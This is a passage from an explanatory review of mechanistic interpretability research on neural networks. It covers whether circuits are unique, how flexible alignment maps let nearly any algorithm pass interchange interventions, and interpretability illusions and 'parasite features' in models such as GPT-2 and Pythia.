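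However, the fall does not show that sharing neurons makes explanations unique. The researchers still explained each gate separately rather than looking for a single account of all of them. Also, all eight gates on their list are weighted sums of "A", "B" and "A and B", plus a constant, so three neurons can hold everything the outputs need without interference, and the experiment therefore did not test networks in superposition. Needing so few values could also explain why the counts stopped falling, since after the first few gates, adding more requires nothing new from the hidden layers.

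Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is still evidence about a small network.

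Other limits of the method could make the counts too low or too high. The mappings assign variables to sets of whole neurons, so the search misses any variable that lies along a rotated direction. More flexible translations would let more algorithms pass, and with no restrictions, nearly any algorithm would. On the other hand, the researchers note that IIA does not fully implement causal abstraction, which they say would account for every low-level state and give a causal reason for leaving a component out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but calls for further theory to complement it.

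### Different neurons, same effect

Researchers can list every explanation for a small group of neurons, but not for a whole language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in three models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz then replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their activations on the simpler question of who the main character is.

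Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Smaller groups were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

The neurons' effects were mostly additive, which suggests a simpler explanation than two separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the model's preference by 1 point. If the model prefers Scar by 2.5 points, any three neurons can change the answer, and the 12 contain four separate groups of three. If it prefers Scar by 7.5 points, a group needs eight neurons, so any two groups overlap. Consistent with this, separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference was weak and in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the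 results, so this comparison is only exploratory.

The groups of neurons also might not store "Simba". Replacing their activations with those from an unrelated two-step question reduced the preference for the right answer by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model. So part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying a different one.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

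*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether circuits that look different work differently. The researchers used five models from Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available training data. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model should predict D. This rule is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

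The study used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models, 75 in all. The extraction method goes through the connections between a model's components and replaces the signal along each one with the signal from a prompt in which the repeated words are random. If this barely changes the output, the method discards the connection. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

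The circuits differed considerably. The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
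| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Most of the variation between circuits had little to do with word frequency. Even two circuits for the same frequency band of the largest model shared fewer than 40% of their connections. Circuits from the same band did overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, so someone who compared only their structure might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

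The last column shows whether the differences matter. The researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one band. In the largest model, adding these raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others (97% as much), so connections that seemed specific to one band were useful for all of them.

By themselves, the connections common to all five conditions kept 67% of the circuit's accuracy in the 160M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. Including every connection that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuits' performance in every model above 70M.

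Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit contains any of them. This method would have hidden most of the differences between circuits. It raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by up to 0.85, because it restored many connections that were not in the circuit.

### Why the circuits are not rival mechanisms

The extraction method can produce different circuits from one mechanism. Suppose that two connections carry the same information and either one is enough. If the method removes the first connection while the second is intact, nothing changes, so it discards the first. The second connection is now essential, so the method keeps it. A small difference between prompts can make the method discard the second connection instead. The resulting circuits differ in structure but describe the same computation.

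Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore describe the circuits as members of an equivalence class, a set of subnetworks that can be swapped for one another without changing the behaviour. Each circuit supports the claim that certain connections are sufficient for the behaviour, and many such claims can be true at once. A conflict arises only if a researcher calls one circuit *the* circuit and infers that the model doesn't use the others.

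The researchers' tests could have found separate mechanisms. To check this, they trained small models on a task with two rules. A word at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, disabling the attention heads (components that move information between words) in the later layers damaged copying but not recall. Disabling the other main components in those layers did the opposite, so the two rules depended on different components.

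In these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by only 0.211. Connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. Their average transfer was −6%, compared with at least 81% between frequency bands. The control shows that the method can detect a large difference in small, specially trained models, but the method may miss subtler differences in a pretrained one.

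Deleting a circuit's connections from a Pythia model gives further evidence that the model has no second, entirely separate circuit for the same task. With such a circuit, the model should still have been able to do the task, but its accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. Any alternative circuit must therefore share something essential with the deleted one. The shared connections also include most of the attention heads that perform the familiar copying procedure, in which some heads record the preceding word and induction heads use this record to find what comes next.

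The researchers' swaps of activations between prompts from different bands also give little evidence about how the models reach their answers. In all models above 70M, the swap produced the source's answer at least 94% of the time, but it worked best late in the network, for instance in layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model. By then the activations may already contain the answer, and different mechanisms could produce an answer in the same format.

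The researchers extracted another 75 circuits for a second task, in which the models chose between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. They ran fewer tests on these circuits but found broadly similar results. Transfer between bands was at least 94%, and a shared core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. In one of the five models, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band.

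The models may still contain several partly independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence directly supports only two sources of variation: noise in the extraction and the existence of several equally good minimal circuits. To test for redundant pathways, researchers would have to disable several circuits together. The extraction method also makes one decision per connection for all word positions and does not separate features within a component, so the study could have missed differences between positions or between features.

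Transfer tests compare only answers, and different algorithms can give the same answers. The argument that Pythia uses a single mechanism therefore depends partly on recognising the copying procedure in the shared core. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not list other algorithms that might fit the same components, although Méloux and colleagues did this for their small networks.

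## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

If researchers may re-describe a network's activations with any invertible map, nearly every network matches every algorithm that solves its task. Both the three-gate model of hierarchical equality and the rival model that stores only the first item's identity would then pass all interchange interventions. The general result was proved in 2025, but philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether almost any object runs almost any program.

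### A stone that runs a program

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used this argument against a simple view of computation. On this view, an object runs a program if we can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the paired states occur in the same order. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a stone in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees in four minutes. If A means "10 or 12 degrees" and B means "11 or 13 degrees", the stone goes through A, B, A and B, so it counts as running the program. With a different pairing, the same warming would count as running a different program.

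David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the pairing must also hold in circumstances that did not occur. In the shade, the stone would have stayed at 10 degrees, and so in state A, while the program would still have moved on to B. Chalmers also required each component of the program's state, such as a memory cell, to correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts to affect each other as the components do. A single temperature has no separate parts to match the several components that a program's state usually has.

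Constructive abstraction imposes both requirements. Geiger, Harding and Icard present their account of implementation as a more precise statement of Chalmers's idea. But researchers usually apply an alignment map first, and if that map is flexible enough, the old argument applies again.

### A proof for unrestricted maps

Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues give the proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They show that for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention. This includes interventions on several variables at once, and interventions that copy values from runs in which the researcher had already intervened. The map may apply any invertible function to each layer's activations. The conditions are:

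1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network prefer it to all others.
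4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own coordinate, placed after those of the variables it depends on, and each layer must have at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that solves the same task. A network that adds numbers cannot match an algorithm that multiplies them, because their ordinary answers differ.

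The researchers prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, satisfy the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are still random, though the proof ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small network trained on hierarchical equality, and no two produced the same activations. These results may be surprising, since a ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. The third condition can fail in language models, where some words may be impossible to output, but this seems to be rare.

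The proof leaves the network's ordinary states alone and chooses what happens in states that only a swap can create. Consider one layer and an algorithm with one variable. The alignment map describes each state of the layer by two coordinates, z for the variable and r for everything else. (Real layers have more coordinates, but two are enough to show the idea.) We number the inputs and build the map as follows:

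1. Give the state that input n produces the coordinates (n, n). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so z determines the value of any variable we want.
2. Consider a swap that copies z from source input 2 into base input 1. The result is (2, 1). No input has these coordinates, so we can still choose which activations they stand for.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer after this swap. Let (2, 1) stand for some unused activations that make the network give this answer.

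Suppose input 1 is A, A, B, B and input 2 is C, C, D, E. We can compare two algorithms for hierarchical equality, one that stores whether the left pair matches and one that stores the first item.

| Coordinates | Answer if z is "left pair matches" | Answer if z is the first item |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| (2, 2) | no | no |
| (2, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 2) | no | yes |

In the third row, the left pair matches in both inputs, so swapping that fact changes nothing. Swapping the first item produces C, A, B, B, for which the answer is no. The algorithms make opposite predictions about both swaps, so an experiment should be able to decide between them. But with unrestricted maps, both algorithms pass as long as the network has activations that lead to each answer, because one map can let (2, 1) stand for activations that lead to "yes" and the other can let it stand for activations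 that lead to "no".

This supply cannot run out. If the network clearly prefers an answer, a small enough change to the activations does not change that answer, so each answer has a region of activations that produce it. Such a region contains more points than any list, even an infinite one. The possible swaps can be listed because the inputs can, so there is always an unused point for the next swap. The last step extends the map to the remaining activations. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the construction goes through the layers in order, and the spare coordinates carry forward all the information that later variables need.

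The result meets Chalmers's conditions as worded, since every variable has its own coordinate and every counterfactual is correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard think it probably applies to all earlier causal accounts of implementation as well as their own. The old argument needed an arbitrary pairing for the states that the stone actually goes through, whereas this one needs it only for states that result from interventions.

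The map also gives very little information about where the variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each high-level variable. The groups in a constructive abstraction are supposed to add this information, but here they don't, because z and r each contain the entire input.

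The proof only shows that a suitable map exists. The map need not be continuous, so two nearly identical states can have unrelated coordinates, and building it requires knowing in advance the right answer to every possible swap. Maps that researchers can actually learn have similar problems, so the theorem matters in practice.

### Learning flexible maps from data

The researchers compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest leaves the activations as they are and searches for groups of whole neurons. The next is an orthogonal matrix, as in distributed alignment search. The most flexible is a reversible network, which divides the activations into two halves, a and b, and computes

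a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. However complicated F and G are, one can recover b by subtracting G(a′) from b′, and then a by subtracting F(b) from a′. Stacking more of these layers, or making F and G wider, makes the map more flexible.

On hierarchical equality, rotations again scored high in the first layer and much lower in the third. Reversible networks with ten layers scored nearly perfectly in all three layers of the network being studied. A flexible map can therefore still recover the two comparisons from layer 3 and change the answer accordingly, so the earlier conclusion that the network stores them separately in layer 1 and has combined them by layer 3 depends on allowing only rotations.

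A flexible map could align the three-gate model even with an untrained network, reaching an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% by chance. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. The input was three pairs of items. P, Q and R stand for the first, second and third pairs matching. The answer is yes if "P and Q" or "Q and R" is true, which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm stores two variables, "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the other stores "Q" and "P or R". The two sets of variables hold different information, because when both of the first algorithm's variables are false, Q could be either true or false.

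The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer, by including swaps in its training and rewarding the answers this algorithm gives. They trained another network to use the second algorithm. When the map used whole neurons or rotations, the correct algorithm scored about 1.0 in each network, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. When the map was a reversible network, the gap almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second. A flexible map can make the wrong algorithm score as well as the correct one, even on new test data.

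Flexible maps did not make every algorithm pass. The algorithm that stores the first item stayed near 50% on hierarchical equality with all three kinds of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for this algorithm if the five conditions hold, so the researchers checked whether the reversible network was too small to represent it. The network could memorise 1,000 swaps, scoring over 0.99 on them, but when trained on 1.28 million it scored at most 0.55 on its training data.

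The distances between activations may explain this. In the trained network's third layer, the closest states with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest with different answers were about 0.09 apart. A map would have to magnify very small differences to recover the first item. Geiger, Harding and Icard make the broader claim that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist, but this was true only of the first-item algorithm.

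### Language models that cannot do the task

The researchers also tested Pythia language models on a task in which the model must work out who receives something. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it answers with the other name. The researchers intervened on half of the coordinates in a middle layer.

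Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes, including those with 31 and 70 million parameters. Models of every size reached a perfect IIA with random weights. The fully trained small models scored lower than their random versions, perhaps because their activations had collapsed into a few directions and hidden the information the map needed.

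The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer versions reached perfect scores only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect scores only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

These results were not completely reliable. Of five versions of the largest model with different random seeds, one never learned the task, and alignment failed for another, even with a flexible map. The maps were also hard to train. For the smallest random model, training the map made no progress for thousands of steps and then suddenly succeeded, so the one failed alignment may only mean that the map was poorly trained.

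A random network does not solve the task, so it breaks the theorem's fifth condition, but the construction shows why it can still score perfectly. The condition matters only for states that ordinary inputs produce. A swap between two different inputs always leads to coordinates such as (2, 1), which no input has, so the map can give them whatever answer the algorithm requires. IIA counts only the answers after swaps. A researcher who also reported the network's accuracy without swaps would notice the problem in random and small models, but this check would not help with P, Q and R, because both networks solved the task.

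### Allowing only linear maps

The most common way to avoid these problems is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. A rotation cannot choose a separate destination for each swap, because the activations after a swap are always

h_new = h(b) + P(h(s) − h(b))

where h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and source inputs, and P projects onto the variable's subspace. The same P has to work for every pair of inputs. In a layer of 16 neurons, a rotation has only 120 adjustable numbers, which is far too few to memorise a million swaps.

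There is also reason to expect networks to store variables linearly. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of activations, so later layers can easily use any variable that can be computed as a weighted sum. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that located variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks by assuming the variables were linear and searching accordingly. These results show that many variables are linear, but they are little evidence about any variables the studies missed.

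Some networks do store variables non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size along that direction. Suppose the sizes for positions one, two and three are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the same symbol comes first and third, the network stores 1.01 along that symbol's direction. No rotation can put the first and third positions on separate coordinates, because both are part of a single number.

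Other apparent counterexamples are weaker. Researchers found a non-linear representation of the board in a model that plays Othello, but later work disputed whether it had to be non-linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, but a linear map can still isolate the plane containing the circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. A linear restriction is therefore a reasonable starting point for language models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, still uses one. But linearity remains an assumption about how networks store information, and a researcher who relies on it may miss real mechanisms.

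*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes the restriction stricter by requiring linear maps that never lengthen a vector, both for reading a representation and for writing it back. This prevents a map from magnifying faint traces of information. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found false matches in language models even when the maps had to be linear.

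*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named for the resulting choice between linear and more flexible maps. Linear maps may miss variables that the network really uses, while sufficiently flexible maps find variables that it does not use, and there is no principled way to choose a point between the two. For the Pythia task, the researchers were inclined to favour linear maps because the scores followed the model's own accuracy, but they admitted that they could not justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. The researchers recommend deciding case by case, depending on whether there is reason to think that the relevant features are linear.

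### The same dispute about probes

Interpretability researchers had already debated this about probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss a property that the network stores in a complicated way, while a powerful probe may succeed by computing the property rather than finding it already computed in the activations. If no layer loses information about the input, a powerful enough probe can recover any property of the input from any layer, even in an untrained network.

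This problem is worse for interventions that use a flexible alignment map, even though interventions were meant to solve it by showing which information the network uses. A probe only reads activations, but an alignment map also writes them. After a swap, the inverse map can turn the new coordinates into whatever activations lead to the desired answer. A flexible map can therefore do much of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

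Researchers proposed several ways to judge probes, and these carry over to alignment maps:

- Hewitt and Liang measured how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, so that one can discount a high score from a probe that memorises easily. Arora and colleagues have already applied this method to causal abstraction.
- Pimentel and colleagues reported accuracy for probes of different complexity instead of choosing one probe.
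- Voita and Titov measured how many bits one needs to describe the labels with the help of the activations, which penalises probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule.

None of these proposals settled the dispute, but reporting scores for maps of different complexity would reveal more than reporting only the best score. An eight-layer map makes the random and trained versions of the largest Pythia model look the same, while a linear map distinguishes them. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the simplest map that fit also identified the correct algorithm in both networks. That test was easy because the researchers had trained the networks to keep the variables on separate groups of neurons. It does not show that simple maps would find the right algorithm in a network that had developed its own way of storing the variables.

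### Testing on new inputs

Another reply is that a genuine alignment should work on inputs that were not used to find it. The theorem does not guarantee this, only that a perfect map exists. Its construction assigns a destination to each swap separately, so the destinations of known swaps cannot be used to predict the destination of a new one.

The Pythia experiments partly support this reply. In the main tests, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the test data used different names, even a flexible map could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model, probably because the map had learned something about particular names. In the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly, and a rotation scored reasonably well. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes this in its main text as a general failure to generalise, but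 its appendix shows that the failure happened only in the random model. In the Alpaca study, the random network's alignment failed its robustness checks in a similar way.

However, testing on new inputs did not expose the problem in the hierarchical equality task. Each item is a random list of four numbers, so almost every test item was new, yet the map for the untrained network still scored over 80%. The tests with P, Q and R also used new random items, and the wrong algorithm still passed. A map can learn a general rule for recognising whether two lists are equal and then apply it to any network that preserves the lists. Generalising to similar inputs therefore rules out memorisation, but it does not show that the network, rather than the map, follows the rule.

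### What a claim of implementation is for

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation. They argue that a strange map is fine if we only care about controlling a network, because it lets us produce every change the algorithm describes and change one variable while leaving the others alone. They compare the theorem to results in control theory proving that any system with a certain behavior must contain a certain structure. The proof could even serve as a recipe for building the required interventions, though following it may be impossible in practice.

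They consider excluding strange maps either by requiring the network's parts to be natural in some deeper sense or by deciding what its states represent on grounds other than their causal roles. Either approach would add something to the interventionist view of causation.

Their own solution is to separate implementation from explanation. A network may implement many algorithms, but only some of them help us understand it. They think we could hardly ask for more than implementation if we wanted to explain one fixed set of responses by one network at one time. In practice, we observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and may not be able to say exactly what the task includes. We want to know what the system would do on other inputs or after more training, and an algorithm is a good explanation if it helps answer these questions.

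They illustrate this with a child who can solve hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child uses the three-gate algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to solve the task with shapes and arrows, because the child only has to apply the same comparison to the arrows. If the child fails, what we took for B2 represented at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

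There is some evidence that variables in language models can support such predictions. Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate variables, and found that these variables helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task where other methods of prediction failed. In one variant, the model still had to judge whether a price was within a range, but the currency was changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The model tended to be right when it processed the new input with the algorithm it already used.

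This gives a better reason to reject the maps in the proof than that they look unnatural. One can build such a map only after working out the right answer for every swap, so it cannot predict anything new. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect maps that use a network's own way of storing information to predict more, and see this as part of the case for linear maps. They also expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, so their argument does not identify one correct class of maps.

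Their standard is harder to apply to the maps that researchers learned for P, Q and R, since these did make correct predictions about new swaps. Researchers would need a test that doesn't use the map and for which the two algorithms give different predictions. For example, they could retrain the network to count slightly different items in the second pair as a match, using only examples in which the first pair matches and the third does not. If the network stores Q as one variable, the change should carry over to examples in which the third pair matches and the first does not. If it computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, the first could change without the second. Because this test uses no alignment map, a flexible map could not produce the result.

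## Can an intervention create the causal role it reports?

An interchange intervention can make an unused property of the input appear to control the output, even if the alignment map is only a rotation. This can happen when the swap connects two directions in activation space that the network never connects. One direction distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the other affects the output but does not normally vary with the property being tested.

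### Swapping along a diagonal

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. Its activation, G, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. Suppose another neuron, N, determines the next verb, so that the model prefers "is" if N is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so N is −0.5 for both.

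We can take "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, and swap activations along the diagonal between the two neurons. The inputs differ by 2 in G and 0 in N. The part of this difference along the diagonal is 1 in each neuron, so the swap adds 1 to both.

| What is swapped | G | N | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| G only | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| N only | −1 | −0.5 | is |
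| Both neurons | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| The diagonal | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The two inputs differ only in G, but the diagonal swap spreads this difference over both neurons, so part of it reaches N. No path in the network leads from gender to the verb, but a researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb's number. The diagonal seems to have the right causal role, since its value depends on gender and changing it changes the verb.

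Distributed alignment search looks for directions whose swaps have the intended effect, so it has every incentive to find such a diagonal.

### The evidence from GPT-2

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this effect an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 Small. The model had to work out who receives something, as in the earlier example with Juana and Kristi, where the right answer is the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

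The MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons between these heads, seemed to contribute little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space, the null space of its output weights, have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the name's position, one in this MLP and one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

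They measured how much each swap reduced the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the model now favors the wrong name on average, as it should if the swap changes the recorded position.

| Activations swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
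| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping the whole MLP, just as the diagonal did in the two-neuron example. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. The direction in the residual stream lost little in the same test. (No part of the residual stream is invisible to every later component, so for this comparison they removed the part that the three main copying heads ignore.)

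The MLP did not need to have learned anything about names. When the researchers replaced its weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect similar directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such an MLP reads the residual stream, so its activations vary with the signal between the components, and its output weights can write in almost any direction.

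They also found directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that made it continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part of each direction. This could explain why a popular method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, since a small change to an MLP's weights can activate the same unused pathway.

Another reading of these results is that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and cancel each other out, so that swapping only one of them reveals a real causal role. Makelov and colleagues find this less plausible, because almost exact cancellation would have to be common and the effect appears even with random weights. But they concede that they have no definition of the true mechanistic explanation by which to judge whether another is an illusion.

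### Does using a null space make an explanation false?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that it does not. They return to a toy network from the original paper, which has three hidden neurons and copies its input x:

```
H1 = x     H2 = 0     H3 = x
output = 2·H2 + H3
```

The natural explanation is that H3 carries the input. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, swapping H3 changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping the component along the diagonal between H1 and H2 also changes the output to 5, because the hidden layer goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

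Wu and colleagues point out that even H3 has a null-space part. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we use only the second vector in the swap, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The test would therefore reject the explanation that everyone accepts.

This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. The original test rescales the vector to length 1 before swapping along its direction, so the output is 5 and nothing is lost. A footnote in the reply says rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The suspicious diagonal also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling it keeps 40%, which is more than H3 does. So neither version of the test can identify the right explanation in this network, which has only one output and therefore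 only one direction that affects its output. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can be informative there.

The reply's general argument does not depend on this example. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and these need not be at right angles to the directions that have no effect on later layers. A genuine variable can therefore have a component in the null space.

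The toy network also has more than one correct description. If we replace H1 and H2 with coordinates along their two diagonals, the network computes x − x + x. One copy of the input cancels another, and swapping a single copy changes the output. Both sides accept this second description of the toy network. Makelov and colleagues reply that an equivalent re-description of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream. They regard the boundaries between these components as natural because the components seem to have different functions. So the disagreement is largely about which variables a researcher may use to describe a network.

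Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model solves the task about 92% of the time, so they would say the search found nothing. They object to measuring preference in log-odds because it can show a large effect when no answer changes. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the log-odds by about 50%. The original paper anticipated this objection and argued that several components often share a task, so three with effects of this size would together be enough to change the answer.

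The experiment with facts has a more serious weakness. The researchers learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The corresponding high-level model does nothing more than return the source's answer, and many places in any network that gives the right answer fit that description.

The original paper showed that a successful swap can work through a path that ordinary inputs do not use, and that a standard search can find such swaps. The reply showed that the presence of a null-space part is not enough to prove that a swap works this way. In practice, the two positions were similar. Atticus Geiger signed the reply and also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

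### Parasite features

The argument about null spaces does not settle the gender example, because G would be just as irrelevant to the verb if the model used it for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues therefore define the problem without mentioning null spaces. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have a property from those that don't, with a threshold on each side of zero. Activations far enough along a steering direction produce one behaviour, and those far enough the other way produce another. An alignment map discovers a parasite feature if it uses the discriminative direction to move activations along a causally independent steering direction, and this makes the network appear to implement an algorithm.

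The weak point of this definition is the term "causally independent", which the researchers say is hard to make exact. They offer two conditions, either of which should usually be sufficient. The first is that the two directions concern unrelated things in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction does not change the point along the steering direction where the output switches. The definition includes the illusions in GPT-2 as a special case. It doesn't require the directions to be at right angles, and both may be active on normal inputs.

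Their main theorem says that some invertible linear map will make the network match the algorithm if three conditions hold:

1. The output behaviour has a steering direction, with a threshold T.
2. The input property has a discriminative direction, with a threshold D.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the activations are far enough apart that

gap / spread > (max + T) / 2D

Here "max" is the furthest that normal activations extend either way along the steering direction, and "gap" is the smallest distance between a normal activation and a steering threshold. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

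Suppose that inputs with the property lie between 1.1 and 1.3 on the discriminative direction, and inputs without it lie between −1.3 and −1.1. With D = 1, the spread is 0.2. Along the steering direction, normal activations lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the output is fixed above 2 or below −2, so T is 2, max is 0.5 and gap is 1.5. The left side of the condition is 7.5 and the right side is 1.25.

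The two sides limit how much the map may amplify a difference when transferring it from one direction to the other. If the map doubles the difference, a swap between classes moves the activations by at least 4.4 along the steering direction, from −0.5 or above to at least 3.9, well past the threshold. A swap within a class moves them by at most 0.4, too little to reach the threshold.

The proof also requires the network to already give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes, a condition the theorem does not list. A swap between two inputs of the same class changes nothing, so if the network's original answer were wrong, it would still be wrong after the swap.

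A rotation cannot amplify in this way, because it reads and writes along the same direction. If the discriminative and steering directions are at right angles, at most half of a difference along one can reach the other. The theorem for rotations therefore has stricter conditions. D must be larger than max + T, and the spreads of a class along the two directions must add up to less than twice the gap. In the example, D is 1 and max + T is 2.5, so the theorem does not apply. The printed proof swaps along the difference between the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way. Swapping along their sum instead gives the stated result. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still be vulnerable to parasites.

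### Gender and verbs, carrying and addition

Sutter and colleagues tested this with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activations, applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of the two.

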